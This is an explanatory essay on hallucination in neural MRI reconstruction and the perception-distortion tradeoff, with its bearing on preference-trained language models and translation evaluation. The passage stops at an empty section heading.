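# What hallucination in image reconstruction teaches about language models trained on human preferences

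## Background: reconstructed images, preference training and the proposed comparison

Image reconstruction recovers a picture from measurements that do not fully determine it. In a brain scan, for example, a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner records radio signals from the body, and software turns them into an image. Much of the newer software uses neural networks trained on large collections of earlier scans. These networks produce sharp pictures from few measurements, but some of the pictures contain structures that the patient does not have. Researchers call such content a hallucination, and they use the same word when a language model cites a book that nobody wrote. In both fields, the term covers content that looks meaningful and plausible but is false or not justified by the evidence given to the system.

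Imaging researchers have an advantage in studying hallucination because they often know the physical rule that links a picture to its measurements. They have proved that making output more realistic can make it less accurate, and they have built tools that check a picture against its measurements and mark where it is uncertain. Developers of language models seem to face a related problem. They commonly train their models to produce answers that people prefer, and an answer can please a reader without being true. How much of the imaging work applies to these models depends on how similar the two problems are.

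### An inverse problem: a brain scan with too few readings

The standard description of a measurement is a short equation:

*y* = *A*(*x*) + *n*

Here *x* is the true image, *y* is the measurement, *n* is noise, and *A* is the forward operator, the known rule that turns the true image into the measurement. Computing *y* from *x* is easy, but recovering *x* from *y*, which is called the inverse problem, is hard whenever *A* discards information.

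An MRI scanner measures wave patterns in the image rather than pixels. Each reading gives the strength of one pattern with a certain width and direction, and the image is the sum of all these patterns. In a head scan, broad patterns carry the overall shape of the head, and fine ones carry edges and small details. The scanner collects the readings line by line while the patient lies still, so skipping lines makes the scan faster but loses the information in those lines.

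Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues simulated a scan of this kind in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026). They took more than 16,500 brain slices from fastMRI, an open collection of raw scanner data, and computed the complete set of readings for each slice. To imitate an eightfold speed-up, they then applied a mask that kept only the 22 central lines, which hold the broadest patterns, and an evenly spaced selection of the others.

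A picture made up entirely of the skipped patterns would give readings of zero, so adding it to a brain image would not change the measurement. The null space is the set of all differences between images that leave the measurement unchanged. Because of it, a great many images fit a single measurement. Noise increases the number, because a difference too faint to stand out from the noise is also undetectable.

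Iagaru and colleagues showed that the invisible differences can include things a doctor would want to see. They took a pineal cyst, a fluid-filled sac near the centre of the brain, from one patient's scan and pasted it into another's, adjusting it so that it barely affected the readings. The edited scan still looked realistic, and the cyst closely resembled the original. They then passed the readings from both versions through a U-Net, a common type of neural network for image tasks. The two reconstructions were nearly identical, and neither contained the cyst. A patient with that cyst would have received an image showing ordinary tissue in its place. The same thing happened when the researchers added or removed blood vessels.

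A larger mass, by contrast, left a clear trace in the readings. When the researchers removed the part of it that the readings could reveal, the remainder looked quite different from the original mass. A reconstruction that agrees with the readings therefore could not insert that mass into the scan of a patient who does not have it. The risk of inserting a false detail depends on both the detail and the forward operator.

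Iagaru and colleagues also quantify this. If the noise is always smaller than ε, then a method whose output agrees with the measurement up to noise can hallucinate a detail only when that detail changes the readings by at most 2ε. One ε comes from the noise in the measurement and the other from the mismatch that the method may leave. Imaging researchers call this agreement data consistency, which means that the reconstruction, passed through the forward operator, must reproduce the measurement up to noise. Data consistency rules out a large class of errors but doesn't protect against the cyst.

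Many images can fit the same measurement, so choosing among them requires a prior, which describes how probable each image is before anyone sees the measurement. Older methods used priors written by hand, such as a preference for smooth images, while learned priors come from training data. Combining the prior with the measurement gives the posterior, which describes how probable each image is given the measurement. A program can report the most probable image, an average, or one image drawn at random in proportion to its probability, which is called posterior sampling. If cysts are rare in the training scans and the measurement cannot show whether a cyst is present, the posterior favours the image without one, which is a sensible guess across many patients but wrong for some of them.

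A better network cannot remove the problem entirely. If two very different realistic images fit the same readings, a method that always returns nearly the same picture for those readings must return one that is far from at least one of the two. Iagaru and colleagues proved a theorem based on this observation. It applies to methods that produce realistic, data-consistent pictures. If such a method's pictures for a given measurement lie close together, it will hallucinate details of a size up to half the largest distance between any two realistic images that fit that measurement. Avoiding this requires more readings, or outputs varied enough to show that several answers remain possible.

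### What counts as a hallucination

Computer-vision researchers once used "hallucination" as a neutral term. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) traces it to super-resolution, the enlargement of small, coarse images, and cites work by Baker and Kanade from 2000. Hallucinating a face meant adding plausible detail that the small image could not supply, which was the program's purpose. The word took on its negative meaning in tasks where people rely on the image being accurate.

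Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, published a more exact definition in June 2026. Content in a reconstructed image is hallucinated, on their account, when it meets three conditions:

- the reconstruction procedure introduced it or substantially amplified it;
- it appears as meaningful image content and does not look like random noise;
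- it is not faithful to the true image in a way that the measurement model justifies.

Under this definition, ordinary errors such as blur, missing texture and small deviations in pixel values are not necessarily hallucinations, even though they make a reconstruction worse.

Jin and colleagues divide hallucinations into two types. Type I covers visible artefacts and unstable structures, such as distorted anatomy, which a viewer can often spot from the reconstruction alone. Type II covers details that look reasonable but disagree with the true image. In one of their examples, a program sharpening a blurred photograph of a face added part of a pair of glasses. A viewer needs the sharp original to know that the glasses are wrong, and it is usually unavailable.

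The definitions do not agree on every case. Jin and colleagues write of content that the procedure introduces, whereas Iagaru and colleagues also count the vanished cyst, which they call a hallucinated absence. The difference is smaller than it appears, because convincing tissue that the measurement did not justify replaces the missing cyst. Iagaru and colleagues concede that the concept has no sharp boundary and that experts in each application must decide which errors matter. They add that common measures of distortion, which average an output's error against the true image, often miss hallucinations because the false details are small.

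Jin and colleagues also asked where such details enter in diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. When such a model reconstructs a picture from a measurement, the prior moves the picture towards something realistic at each step, and a correction then moves it towards agreement with the measurement. False detail can enter through the prior, and the correction can do little to remove it where the measurement only weakly constrains the picture.

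To test this account, they made the prior's part of each step less sensitive to small changes in the picture and left the measurement correction unchanged. They tried this on photographs of faces with a large square cut out. Human judges preferred the altered method in 91.9% of the cases where a majority had a preference, and in 91.1% when they could also see the true face. On deblurred photographs of general subjects, most of the evidence was weaker because ties were common. The results support the idea that the prior matters most where the measurement leaves a gap, such as a missing square.

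### A case from the clinic

Deep Resolve Boost is a commercial product that uses a neural network to reconstruct MRI scans from raw scanner data. Siemens Healthineers' *Deep Resolve Boost* page advertises a complete knee examination in two minutes "without compromising image resolution" and lists three strengths of noise removal.

A clinical evaluation by Hakim and colleagues in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology* compared accelerated scans made with the product against standard ones. According to the findings quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases. It was at least as good as the standard scan's in 95.7% of sequences (a sequence is one series of images made with particular scanner settings). But artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3% of the accelerated sequences, and new ones appeared in 84.8%, commonly in the brainstem and deep grey matter.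 Several regions, including the hippocampus, were also harder to see.

If the 95.7% and the 84.8% refer to the same set of sequences, then at least 80% of them had new artefacts while their overall quality stayed the same or improved. An impression of overall quality was evidently a poor guide to whether the network had added artefacts. In two patients, the new artefacts were in the temporal lobes and could have been mistaken for signs of disease. Other images from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D ones, confirmed that there were no lesions.

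The 84.8% refers to artefacts, a broader term than hallucinations, so it is probably not a rate of hallucinations in the strict sense. It is also not a rate of wrong diagnoses. Comparing a fast scan with a standard one does not isolate the network's contribution. Zeller, in guidance published by the manufacturer, warns that weaker signal, noise removal and data-consistency constraints can all affect texture and how artefacts appear.

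A hip scan is a clearer example of invented disease. *Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI*, a case report from the university hospital in Bern, compares a conventional image that took 3 minutes 3 seconds with an accelerated one that took 2 minutes 3 seconds. The conventional image showed an intact joint, but the accelerated image showed cartilage peeling away and a diffuse cartilage defect at the head of the femur. The report attributes both false findings to Deep Resolve Boost. One case cannot establish how often this happens.

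Other evaluations are more favourable. For *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, four neuroradiologists rated 113 pairs of sequences from 26 patients on a five-point scale, without knowing which scan in each pair was accelerated. The conclusion stated in the title is compatible with the findings of Hakim and colleagues, who also found that quality mostly held up. But a quality rating can miss a Type II hallucination, which looks reasonable in isolation. Haller et al. (2025), in *The Current Status of AI-accelerated MRI Techniques in Clinical Use*, list the technology's benefits, including shorter waiting lists and less blurring from movement, but caution that invented or disappearing lesions are possible at very high acceleration.

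### How developers train a language model on preferences

Developers begin building a language model with pretraining, in which they train a neural network on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from those before it. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to give higher probability to the token that came next in the text. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage fluently and appropriately. It has also absorbed a great many facts, but its training rewarded likely continuations, which can be false.

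Developers then usually train the model on examples of good answers written by people, so that it responds to questions instead of continuing them. Preference training comes next. Human raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers collect many of these choices and can use them in either of two ways.

The older method uses a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices to score answers. The language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the recorded pairs, making each chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

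Both methods include a penalty for drifting from the starting model. A reward model learns from a limited range of answers, and its scores become unreliable for text unlike those answers. Without a penalty, training could push the language model towards odd text that gets undeservedly high scores. The penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from their starting values, and developers choose how heavily it counts. Direct preference optimisation builds the penalty into its training formula. Either method produces a preference-optimised model.

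In this procedure, no one checks the facts unless the raters do. A rater may lack the time to look up a date or the training to judge a medical claim, and may then choose the answer that reads better. How often that happens and what else raters reward are empirical questions.

### The proposed comparison

Chen and colleagues survey models that handle both images and text, and sort hallucinations by what they contradict. A faithfulness hallucination conflicts with the input, as when a model describes a picture of apples as peaches. A factuality hallucination conflicts with established knowledge, as when a model identifies the Louvre as the Egyptian pyramids.

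Suppose a doctor gives a language model a written scan report and asks whether the report mentions a cyst. The report serves as the measurement *y*, and anyone can check the answer against it. If the doctor instead asks who first described pineal cysts, and the model has no document or search engine, it must answer from its weights alone, which is called closed-book answering. This case has no obvious *y*, so a consistency check has nothing to compare the answer with.

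Three correspondences would let methods from imaging pass to text. Each is a hypothesis.

| In image reconstruction | Proposed counterpart in text | What would have to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Realism: the outputs as a whole have the same distribution as real images | Fluent answers that people like | Raters prefer text because it resembles what people write |
| Data consistency: the picture reproduces the measurement up to noise | Groundedness: the supplied sources support every claim in the answer | A document constrains an answer much as scanner readings constrain an image |
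| Uncertainty map: a display beside the picture shows, place by place, how far the values could be wrong | Abstention: the model declines to answer or says that it does not know | Declining tells the reader where the doubt lies and how large it is |

There are reasons to doubt all three. Realism is a property of a whole collection of outputs, whereas a preference score, which measures how much raters or a model of raters like an answer, applies to a single output. Ordinary human writing contains typing errors, digressions and dull sentences, so a model that gave raters only what they liked best could end up writing less like a person than it did before.

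Groundedness lacks a forward operator. MRI researchers can use physics to calculate exactly what readings a given brain image should produce, but no equation can derive the supporting document from an answer, so somebody has to judge whether a passage supports a claim. Abstention is also coarser than an uncertainty map, which marks the doubtful parts of an image and leaves the image in place, because a model that declines to answer also withholds whatever it had right.

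## The tradeoff between realism and accuracy: what is proved and when it applies

By 2017, engineers who restored degraded photographs had noticed that the programs with the smallest errors often produced less natural pictures than programs with larger errors. Many of them blamed the way they measured error and looked for a measure closer to human vision. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that no measure of error removes the conflict between accuracy and realism. Their theorem is the main reason to suspect that training for realistic output reduces accuracy, but it holds only under certain conditions, and the size of the loss varies a good deal from case to case.

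### Scoring accuracy and scoring realism

Distortion compares each reconstruction with its true image. An error rule Δ(*x*, *x̂*) takes a true image *x* and a reconstruction *x̂*. It gives zero when the two are identical and never gives a negative number. Distortion is the average of this error over all the images that the program will meet:

distortion = E[Δ(*X*, *X̂*)]

Here E stands for the average, and the capital letters stand for images drawn at random. The most common rule is squared error, the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels.

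Realism, which Blau and Michaeli call perceptual quality, ignores the true image. They explain it with a game in which an observer sees one picture, equally likely to be a real image or the program's output, and has to say which it is. The best possible observer would succeed with probability

success = ½ + ½ × TV

TV is the total-variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of pictures. If the program's outputs have the same distribution as real images, TV is 0 and the observer does no better than a coin toss. If no picture could come from both sources, TV is 1 and the observer is always right. The theory also works with other divergences, meaning measures that are zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Researchers don't yet know which divergence best matches human perception.

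Perfect realism is easy to achieve on its own but difficult to combine with accuracy. A program could ignore the scanner's measurements and give each patient a real scan of a randomly chosen stranger. No observer could distinguish these images from real scans, but the error would be very large.

### Why the most accurate output looks unnatural

Blau and Michaeli illustrate the conflict with a signal that can be −1, 0 or 1. The measurement adds noise with a variance of 1. Suppose −1 and 1 each have a probability of 0.4, and 0 has a probability of 0.2.

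Suppose the measurement is 0.5. Combining it with the prior gives a probability of about 0.20 for −1, 0.27 for 0 and 0.54 for 1. The answer with the smallest expected squared error is the probability-weighted average of these values, about 0.34. The true signal never takes that value. Almost every output of this method falls between the permitted values, so an observer could identify its outputs as fakes every time.

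The same thing happens with images. If an edge could lie in several places, averaging the possible sharp images smears it. The smear keeps the expected squared error low because it is never very far from any of the possibilities, but real photographs rarely contain such smears.

A program can avoid averaging by always returning the most probable value. In the example, it would return 1 for every positive reading and −1 for every negative one. Each output is a value that the signal can take, but the program never returns 0, which is the true value one time in five. The total-variation distance is 0.2, and the best observer is right 60% of the time. A program of this kind never returns 0 if the outer values are each more than about 1.65 times as probable as 0.

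Blau and Michaeli demonstrated both effects on handwritten digits. They mixed 54,000 small pictures of digits with 5,400 blank ones, added noise and restored the pictures by each rule. Averaging produced blurred digits. Choosing the most probable picture produced more and more blanks as the noise increased. All the blanks were identical, so the blank picture had a prior probability of 1/11, while each particular digit picture had a prior probability of 1/59,400. The blank was therefore the most probable choice when the noisy picture gave little information about the original.

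For a single problem, an error rule can favour outputs with the right distribution. If 0 never occurred in the example, choosing the most probable value would return −1 and 1 equally often, matching the real distribution. Blau and Michaeli proved that no error rule can guarantee such a match once the problem is allowed to change slightly. The output that minimises expected error for a given measurement does not depend on how often that measurement occurs. To match the real distribution however often each measurement occurs, the program would have to draw its outputs from the posterior. But a program that minimises error can vary its output for a measurement only among pictures that tie for the smallest expected error. It could then return only some of those pictures without losing accuracy, and its outputs would again have the wrong distribution.

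### The best realism available at a given error

The theory centers on a function *P*(*D*), which gives the smallest divergence from real images that any method can achieve while keeping its distortion at or below *D*. Blau and Michaeli proved two things about the function's shape.

The smallest achievable divergence never increases as the error limit *D* grows, because every method that meets a stricter limit also meets a looser one.

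The function is also convex, meaning that its curve never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. The reason is that any two methods on the curve can be combined by tossing a fair coin for each measurement to decide which to run. The combined method's distortion is the average of theirs, and its outputs are an even mixture of theirs. For the usual divergences, this mixture is no further from the real distribution than the two methods are on average. The combined method therefore does at least as well as the midpoint of the line between them, and the best method at that distortion may do better.

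Because of this shape, the tradeoff is harshest at the two ends. When a program's error is already close to the lowest possible, reducing it a little more requires giving up a lot of realism. Making an almost perfectly realistic program slightly more realistic adds a lot of error.

The proof uses no special property of the error rule, so it covers rules designed to imitate human vision. In Blau and Michaeli's experiments, though, the tradeoff tended to be milder for rules that captured similarity of content. A curve that never increases can also have flat stretches, so the theorem does not guarantee that greater realism increases error in a particular problem. If the measurement fully identifies the true image, a program can return that image with perfect realism and no error.

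Blau and Michaeli also proved that perfect realism requires at most twice the least possible squared error. This is a loss of at most 3 decibels on the logarithmic scale that engineers use for image quality.

Posterior sampling, which returns one random draw from the posterior, has exactly twice the lowest achievable mean squared error. Given the measurement, the true image and the sampled image are independent draws from the same distribution, so the average squared distance between them is twice the variance of that distribution. The method with the least error returns the mean of the distribution, and its error equals the variance.

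### What perfect realism costs in a simple case

The factor of two is an upper limit, and an example with a single number shows that the increase in error can be much smaller. Let the true value *X* follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The measurement is *Y* = *X* + *N*, where the noise *N* is also Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of *X*. If a program estimates *X* by multiplying *Y* by a number *a*, its average squared error is 1 − 2*a* + 2*a*².

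The error is smallest, at 0.5, when *a* is ½. But the outputs then have a variance of only 0.5, half that of the real values, so they cluster too closely around zero. This is the equivalent of blur for a single number.

Dividing *Y* by √2 instead gives outputs with a variance of 1, exactly matching the real distribution, but raises the error to 2 − √2, or about 0.586. Posterior sampling takes *Y*/2 and adds fresh noise with a variance of 0.5. Its outputs also match the real distribution, but its error is 1.0.

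An observer who saw only the outputs could not tell either method's results from real values. Yet rescaling costs 17% more error than the minimum, while posterior sampling costs 100% more. The price of realism therefore depends on how a program obtains it. The same calculation gives the errors at other noise levels:

| Noise variance | Least possible error | Perfect realism by rescaling | Perfect realism by posterior sampling |
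|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1.80 | 1.98 |

Rescaling loses its advantage as the measurement becomes less informative. With a noise variance of 99, the measurement contains almost no information about the true value, so a program that must produce realistic outputs can do little more than guess.

Blau and Michaeli considered only programs that multiply *Y* by a constant in this example. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, derived a formula that confirms 0.586 as the lowest error that any perfectly realistic method can achieve here. They measured distortion by squared error and realism by the Wasserstein-2 distance. To find this distance, one pairs up values from two distributions so that the average squared difference within pairs is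 as small as possible, and then takes the square root. With these measures, the least error at a given divergence *P* is

*D*(*P*) = *D*₀ + (*P*₀ − *P*)²

*D*₀ is the lowest possible error when realism is not required. *P*₀ is the distance between the real distribution and the outputs of the method that achieves *D*₀. The formula applies for *P* up to *P*₀, after which the error stays at *D*₀. In the example, *D*₀ is 0.5 and *P*₀ is about 0.293. Perfect realism, where *P* is zero, adds 0.293², or about 0.086, to the error.

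Given a mild technical condition, the formula holds for any distribution of images and any kind of measurement. The extra error grows with the square of the improvement in realism, so closing half the gap to perfect realism adds only a quarter of the error that closing all of it would add. Freirich and colleagues also proved that every point on the curve can be reached by taking a weighted average of the outputs of two methods. The first has the least error of any method, and the second has the least error of any perfectly realistic method.

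Researchers blended the outputs of two networks that enlarge photographs, EDSR, which has low error, and ESRGAN, which produces realistic detail. One blend had almost the same error as an existing program, SRGAN (18.15 for the blend and 18.09 for SRGAN on their scale), but its outputs were closer to the statistics of real photographs. The researchers estimated realism from the averages and correlations of pixels in 1.6 million small patches, which gives only a lower limit on the true distance between the outputs and real photographs. The comparison is still good evidence that SRGAN's outputs were less realistic than they needed to be at that level of error.

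Freirich and colleagues conclude that posterior sampling is often not the most accurate way to obtain perfect realism. Under an assumption that is reasonable for natural images, it is the most accurate way when the measurement fully determines some components of the image and gives no information about the rest. An MRI scan with skipped readings does not fit this description, because the wave patterns it records give clues about the ones it misses, and learned reconstruction methods depend on those clues.

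Several newer methods use these results. *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad, 2024) first predicts the average of the possible images and then transforms it into a realistic one, aiming for the least squared error that perfect realism allows. *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate of the most probable image, as a stand-in for the average. It adds noise to this estimate and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise by posterior sampling. Adding a little noise keeps the result near the accurate end of the curve, and adding more moves it toward ordinary posterior sampling, which it reaches at the maximum amount.

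### What happened with sixteen real programs

Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs that enlarge photographs to four times their width and height. They measured distortion in six ways and realism with NIQE, an automatic score of how far a picture departs from the statistics of natural images. No program combined low distortion with high realism on any of the six distortion measures.

Among programs far from the empty corner, lower error tended to go with greater realism, but near the corner it went with less. Someone who tested only weak programs would therefore conclude that accuracy and realism improve together. According to Blau and Michaeli, all programs of this kind up to 2016 had fairly low error and poor realism. The most realistic programs in the comparison had a root-mean-square error almost √2 times that of the most accurate ones, so their squared error was nearly double, about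 what posterior sampling would produce.

The theorem proves that some region must remain empty, but the plots show only roughly where it lies, because a better program might fill part of the empty corner. NIQE is also an imperfect stand-in for a divergence between distributions. One program left crosshatch patterns in its pictures and scored so badly on NIQE that it did not fit on the plots, although other automatic measures of realism gave different results. Because each kind of score misses something, Blau and Michaeli recommend reporting both a score that compares the output with the true image and one that does not.

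They also trained one type of network to remove noise from the digit pictures, with two goals, low squared error and outputs that another network could not distinguish from real digits. Increasing the weight on the second goal gradually changed the results from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate. At one setting, the network had the same error as the rule that always returns the most probable picture, but its outputs were far more realistic. That rule was therefore well away from the best achievable curve, and its level of accuracy did not require such unrealistic pictures.

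### Uncertainty and a stricter meaning of realism

Squared error measures how large the mistakes are. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, studied how unpredictable they are, because they regard this uncertainty as the source of hallucinations. Their measure is entropy power:

*N* = exp(2*h*/*d*) / (2π*e*)

Here *h* is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a random quantity is, and *d* is the number of values in it, such as the number of pixels in an image. For a single Gaussian value, entropy power is the variance.

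The inherent uncertainty of a problem is the entropy power of the true image given the measurement. It describes the information lost in the measurement, and no method's errors can have lower uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues proved that the lowest achievable uncertainty rises as outputs become more realistic. At perfect realism, it is at least twice the inherent uncertainty, and exactly twice for Gaussian distributions. In the example with signal and noise variances of 1, the inherent uncertainty is 0.5, so the lowest achievable uncertainty at perfect realism is 1.0.

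The rescaling method achieved perfect realism in the same example at an error of only 0.586 because Blau and Michaeli define realism less strictly than Cohen and colleagues. Blau and Michaeli compare the distribution of all outputs with that of all real images. Cohen and colleagues require the outputs for each measurement to match the distribution of true images that could have produced that measurement. In their version of the game, the observer sees the measurement as well as the picture. An observer who could see *Y* would soon notice that a rescaling program always returns *Y*/√2, whereas the true value varies for the same *Y*. Only posterior sampling passes this test perfectly, so perfect realism under the stricter definition requires the larger error.

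The appropriate definition depends on what the reader can see. A doctor looking at a scan does not usually examine the raw scanner readings, so the looser definition fits her situation better. The situation of someone who reads a summary beside the original document is closer to the stricter definition.

The theorem concerns the randomness that realistic output adds and does not count false details, so it has a narrower bearing on hallucinations than the paper's title suggests. Adding a constant to a quantity does not change its entropy. If a program always returns the same output for a given measurement, its errors are therefore exactly as unpredictable as the true image, however bad the output is. A program that put the same false cyst into every scan would have the lowest possible uncertainty.

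Cohen and colleagues tested the tradeoff on programs that enlarge photographs and programs that fill in missing regions. No program combined low uncertainty with high realism, and higher uncertainty generally went with higher distortion. They used an upper bound on the uncertainty because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. *CHEM* (2025), a paper on measuring hallucinations in image processing, raises the same difficulty and adds that measures of this kind rate a model as a whole, so a doctor cannot use them to identify which part of a particular scan to distrust.

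### Refinements from the theory of compression

Work on image compression has since shown even more clearly that the definition matters. A compression program selects which information to keep, so the tradeoff includes the number of stored bits as well as distortion and realism. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) describes several ways to formulate the realism requirement in this setting.

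The loosest version requires each symbol (one element of the signal) to have the right distribution on its own. A stricter version requires the whole sequence to have the right distribution, including the relations between symbols. Another version applies the requirement separately for each compressed file, which resembles what Cohen and colleagues require for each measurement.

For a Gaussian signal with a variance of 1, stored at half a bit per symbol, the formulas in the overview give a minimum squared error of 0.5. Requiring perfect realism for each symbol raises the minimum to about 0.586. Requiring it for the whole sequence, or for each compressed file, raises the minimum to 1.0.

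The two higher figures assume that the compressing and decompressing programs do not share random numbers. If they share an unlimited supply, the error for the whole sequence falls back to 0.586, because the compressing program can take the random numbers into account when it chooses what to store. Chen and Khisti describe a setting in which requiring realism exactly doubles the least error, but changing the definition of realism or the shared randomness is enough to lower the error.

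A program that reconstructs video can aim for realism in each frame separately or in the whole series of frames up to the current one. Treating the frames together makes the motion more consistent, but Chen and Khisti report that reconstruction errors then carry over into later frames. Errors are easier to correct when the program treats each frame separately.

### A checklist for applying the theorem

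A developer whose language model became less accurate after preference training should check that four conditions hold before attributing the loss to this tradeoff.

- The evidence leaves more than one answer possible. If a scan report states clearly that there is no cyst, a model that describes one has made an avoidable error. A sentence with several correct translations does meet the condition. Supplying more evidence, such as extra scanner readings or another document, can reduce the least possible error and shift the entire curve.

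- The mix of tasks stays the same. Each curve belongs to one distribution of true answers and measurements. If a developer tests a model on easy questions before training and harder ones afterwards, the rise in errors says nothing about a tradeoff with realism.

- Realism means closeness between two distributions. Even for images, as *A Synonymous Variational Perspective on the Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2026) points out, using such a divergence to represent perceptual quality is a modelling assumption. A preference score is further removed, because it rates individual answers, so a higher score does not bring a model within the scope of the theorem.

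- The system is close to the best achievable curve. Away from the curve, better training could improve accuracy and realism together, so a loss of accuracy may simply reflect a poor method. Imaging researchers can estimate the accurate end of the curve by training a network to minimise squared error and testing it against known images. For a language model, the developer would need reference answers, a suitable measure of error and a comparison model trained for accuracy alone.

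## Measuring accuracy and realism separately in text

Machine translation is one of the language tasks most like image reconstruction, because an evaluator can check every output against a source text. Early evaluators gave translations two scores. Those working for the ALPAC project in the 1960s rated intelligibility and fidelity to the original, and those working for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in the 1990s rated fluency and adequacy. Most researchers later used a single score. In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025), Flamich, Vilar and colleagues prove a version of Blau and Michaeli's theorem for translation and therefore argue for a return to two scores.

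### Two scores for a translation system

Accuracy compares a candidate translation with the source sentence, with a human translator's version, or with both. If *x* is the source, *r* the human reference and *c* the candidate, the error is Δ(*x*, *r*, *c*). It must be smallest when the candidate has the same meaning as the other two. A system's accuracy is its average error with the sign reversed:

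accuracy = −E[Δ(*x*, *r*, *c*)]

An accuracy score doesn't have to use all three texts (the source, the candidate and the reference). For example, chrF measures how many short strings of letters the candidate shares with the reference, without using the source. Comet, a neural network trained to predict human quality ratings, uses all three. Fluency also affects Comet's score, but Flamich and colleagues class Comet as an accuracy score because it compares the candidate with other texts.

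Naturalness, their term for realism, leaves the source out:

naturalness = −*D*(*Q*, *R*)

*Q* is the distribution of everything the system writes, *R* is the distribution of text in a monolingual corpus (text in the target language only), and *D* is a divergence between them. Naturalness is at most zero, and it equals zero when the two distributions are identical.

The accuracy-naturalness function gives the best accuracy available at each level of naturalness:

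*A*(*N*) = the highest accuracy of any system whose naturalness is at least *N*

This is the imaging curve with its axes swapped and its signs reversed. It never rises as *N* increases, and for the usual divergences it is concave, whereas the imaging curve is convex.

The German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" is a simple case of the conflict, because *Lehrerin* means a female teacher. "My teacher is nice" is ordinary English but omits her sex, and adding it, as in "My female teacher is nice," sounds odd. Japanese honorifics are harder still, because spelling out every social relation they express would produce very strange English. Flamich and colleagues expect a mild tradeoff between close languages, such as Spanish and Catalan, and a harsher one between German and Japanese, though their theorem does not quantify the difference.

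### Why the corpus must be independent of the translation pairs

Accuracy and naturalness trade off only if the most accurate system falls short of perfect naturalness, and that depends on which corpus defines natural text. Suppose a developer found the most accurate possible system and made everything it wrote the standard for natural German. The system would then be perfectly natural as well as the most accurate, so there would be no tradeoff.

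Flamich and colleagues rule this out by requiring the developer to choose the corpus independently of the pairs of source sentences and reference translations. The output of the most accurate system depends on those pairs, so a standard built from it would define natural German differently for translations from English and from Japanese. With an independent corpus, the most accurate system could match *R* only by coincidence. If it does not, concavity implies that any further gain in naturalness must reduce the best available accuracy.

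This argument shows that a tradeoff is very likely, but not that awkward phrasing causes it. If the corpus contained only news and the source sentences came from recipes, an observer could pick out even flawless translations by their topic.

A theorem in the paper's appendix covers the case where the corpus is the set of human reference translations, which do depend on the pairs. If some source sentences have more than one possible human translation, Blau and Michaeli's result about error rules also holds for accuracy scores.

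### The experiments on a translation competition

Flamich and colleagues estimated the curve with English sentences from WMT24, a 2024 translation competition. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, to generate 1,024 candidate German translations of each sentence, and scored each candidate's accuracy with chrF and Comet.

To measure naturalness, they used a smaller language model, Gemma2 2B, to calculate log-perplexity, the average negative log-probability per token. It is low when the model assigns the text a high probability. They measured a system's distance from natural German as the difference between the average log-perplexity of its output and that of 20,000 entries from a 2024 collection of German news.

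For each sentence they selected the candidate with the highest value of

accuracy + β × average log-probability per token

and then averaged both scores over the selected candidates. Raising the weight β from 0.0001 to 10,000 shifted the selection from the most accurate candidates to the most predictable ones.

The resulting curve was decreasing and concave, as the theorem predicts, but this is weak evidence for it. Maximising a weighted sum of any two scores, even unrelated ones, over a fixed set of candidates and then varying the weight gives a curve of this shape, unless the same candidates are best on both. The curve does show that chrF and Comet favoured different Gemma2 candidates often enough to produce a visible tradeoff.

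The curve is also too optimistic, as Flamich and colleagues acknowledge. The selection procedure uses the reference translation to choose a candidate, which a real system cannot do. Suppose human translators use two phrasings equally often. The procedure can pick whichever one the reference contains, but a real system has to choose without seeing the reference and will miss half the time. All the systems in the competition fell below the curve, as this difference would lead us to expect.

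Log-perplexity is also only one critic, and it is flawed. Suppose natural text consists of two sentences, one appearing 75% of the time and the other 25%. Under a language model that has learned these proportions exactly, natural text averages 0.81 bits per sentence, while the output of a system that writes only the common sentence averages 0.42. The system would appear more natural than natural text. Measuring the difference from the corpus average catches this failure, but very different collections of text can have the same average. One correction, suggested in an appendix, is to subtract an estimate of how varied the system's output is, based on how far a Zip program can compress it.

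The human ratings are better evidence. For three language pairs, raters had marked individual errors in the competition's translations. Flamich and colleagues counted mistranslations, additions and omissions against adequacy, and faults such as bad grammar and unnatural style against fluency. Adequacy and fluency rose together among the weaker systems, but among the strongest, one tended to fall as the other rose, most clearly for English to German and Japanese to Chinese. Some of this pattern is automatic, because in any group of systems where none beats another on both scores, a higher score on one must come with a lower score on the other. The raters could also see the source text, so their fluency ratings were not entirely independent of it.

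The translation company Unbabel tuned its entry to Comet. The entry led the competition on automatic scores, but human raters preferred others. Its adequacy was strong, but its fluency was weak. Unbabel's system differed from its rivals in other ways, so this case does not prove that the tuning caused the weakness. Still, a developer who watched only the automatic scores would have missed the weak fluency.

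### Avoiding errors by covering less

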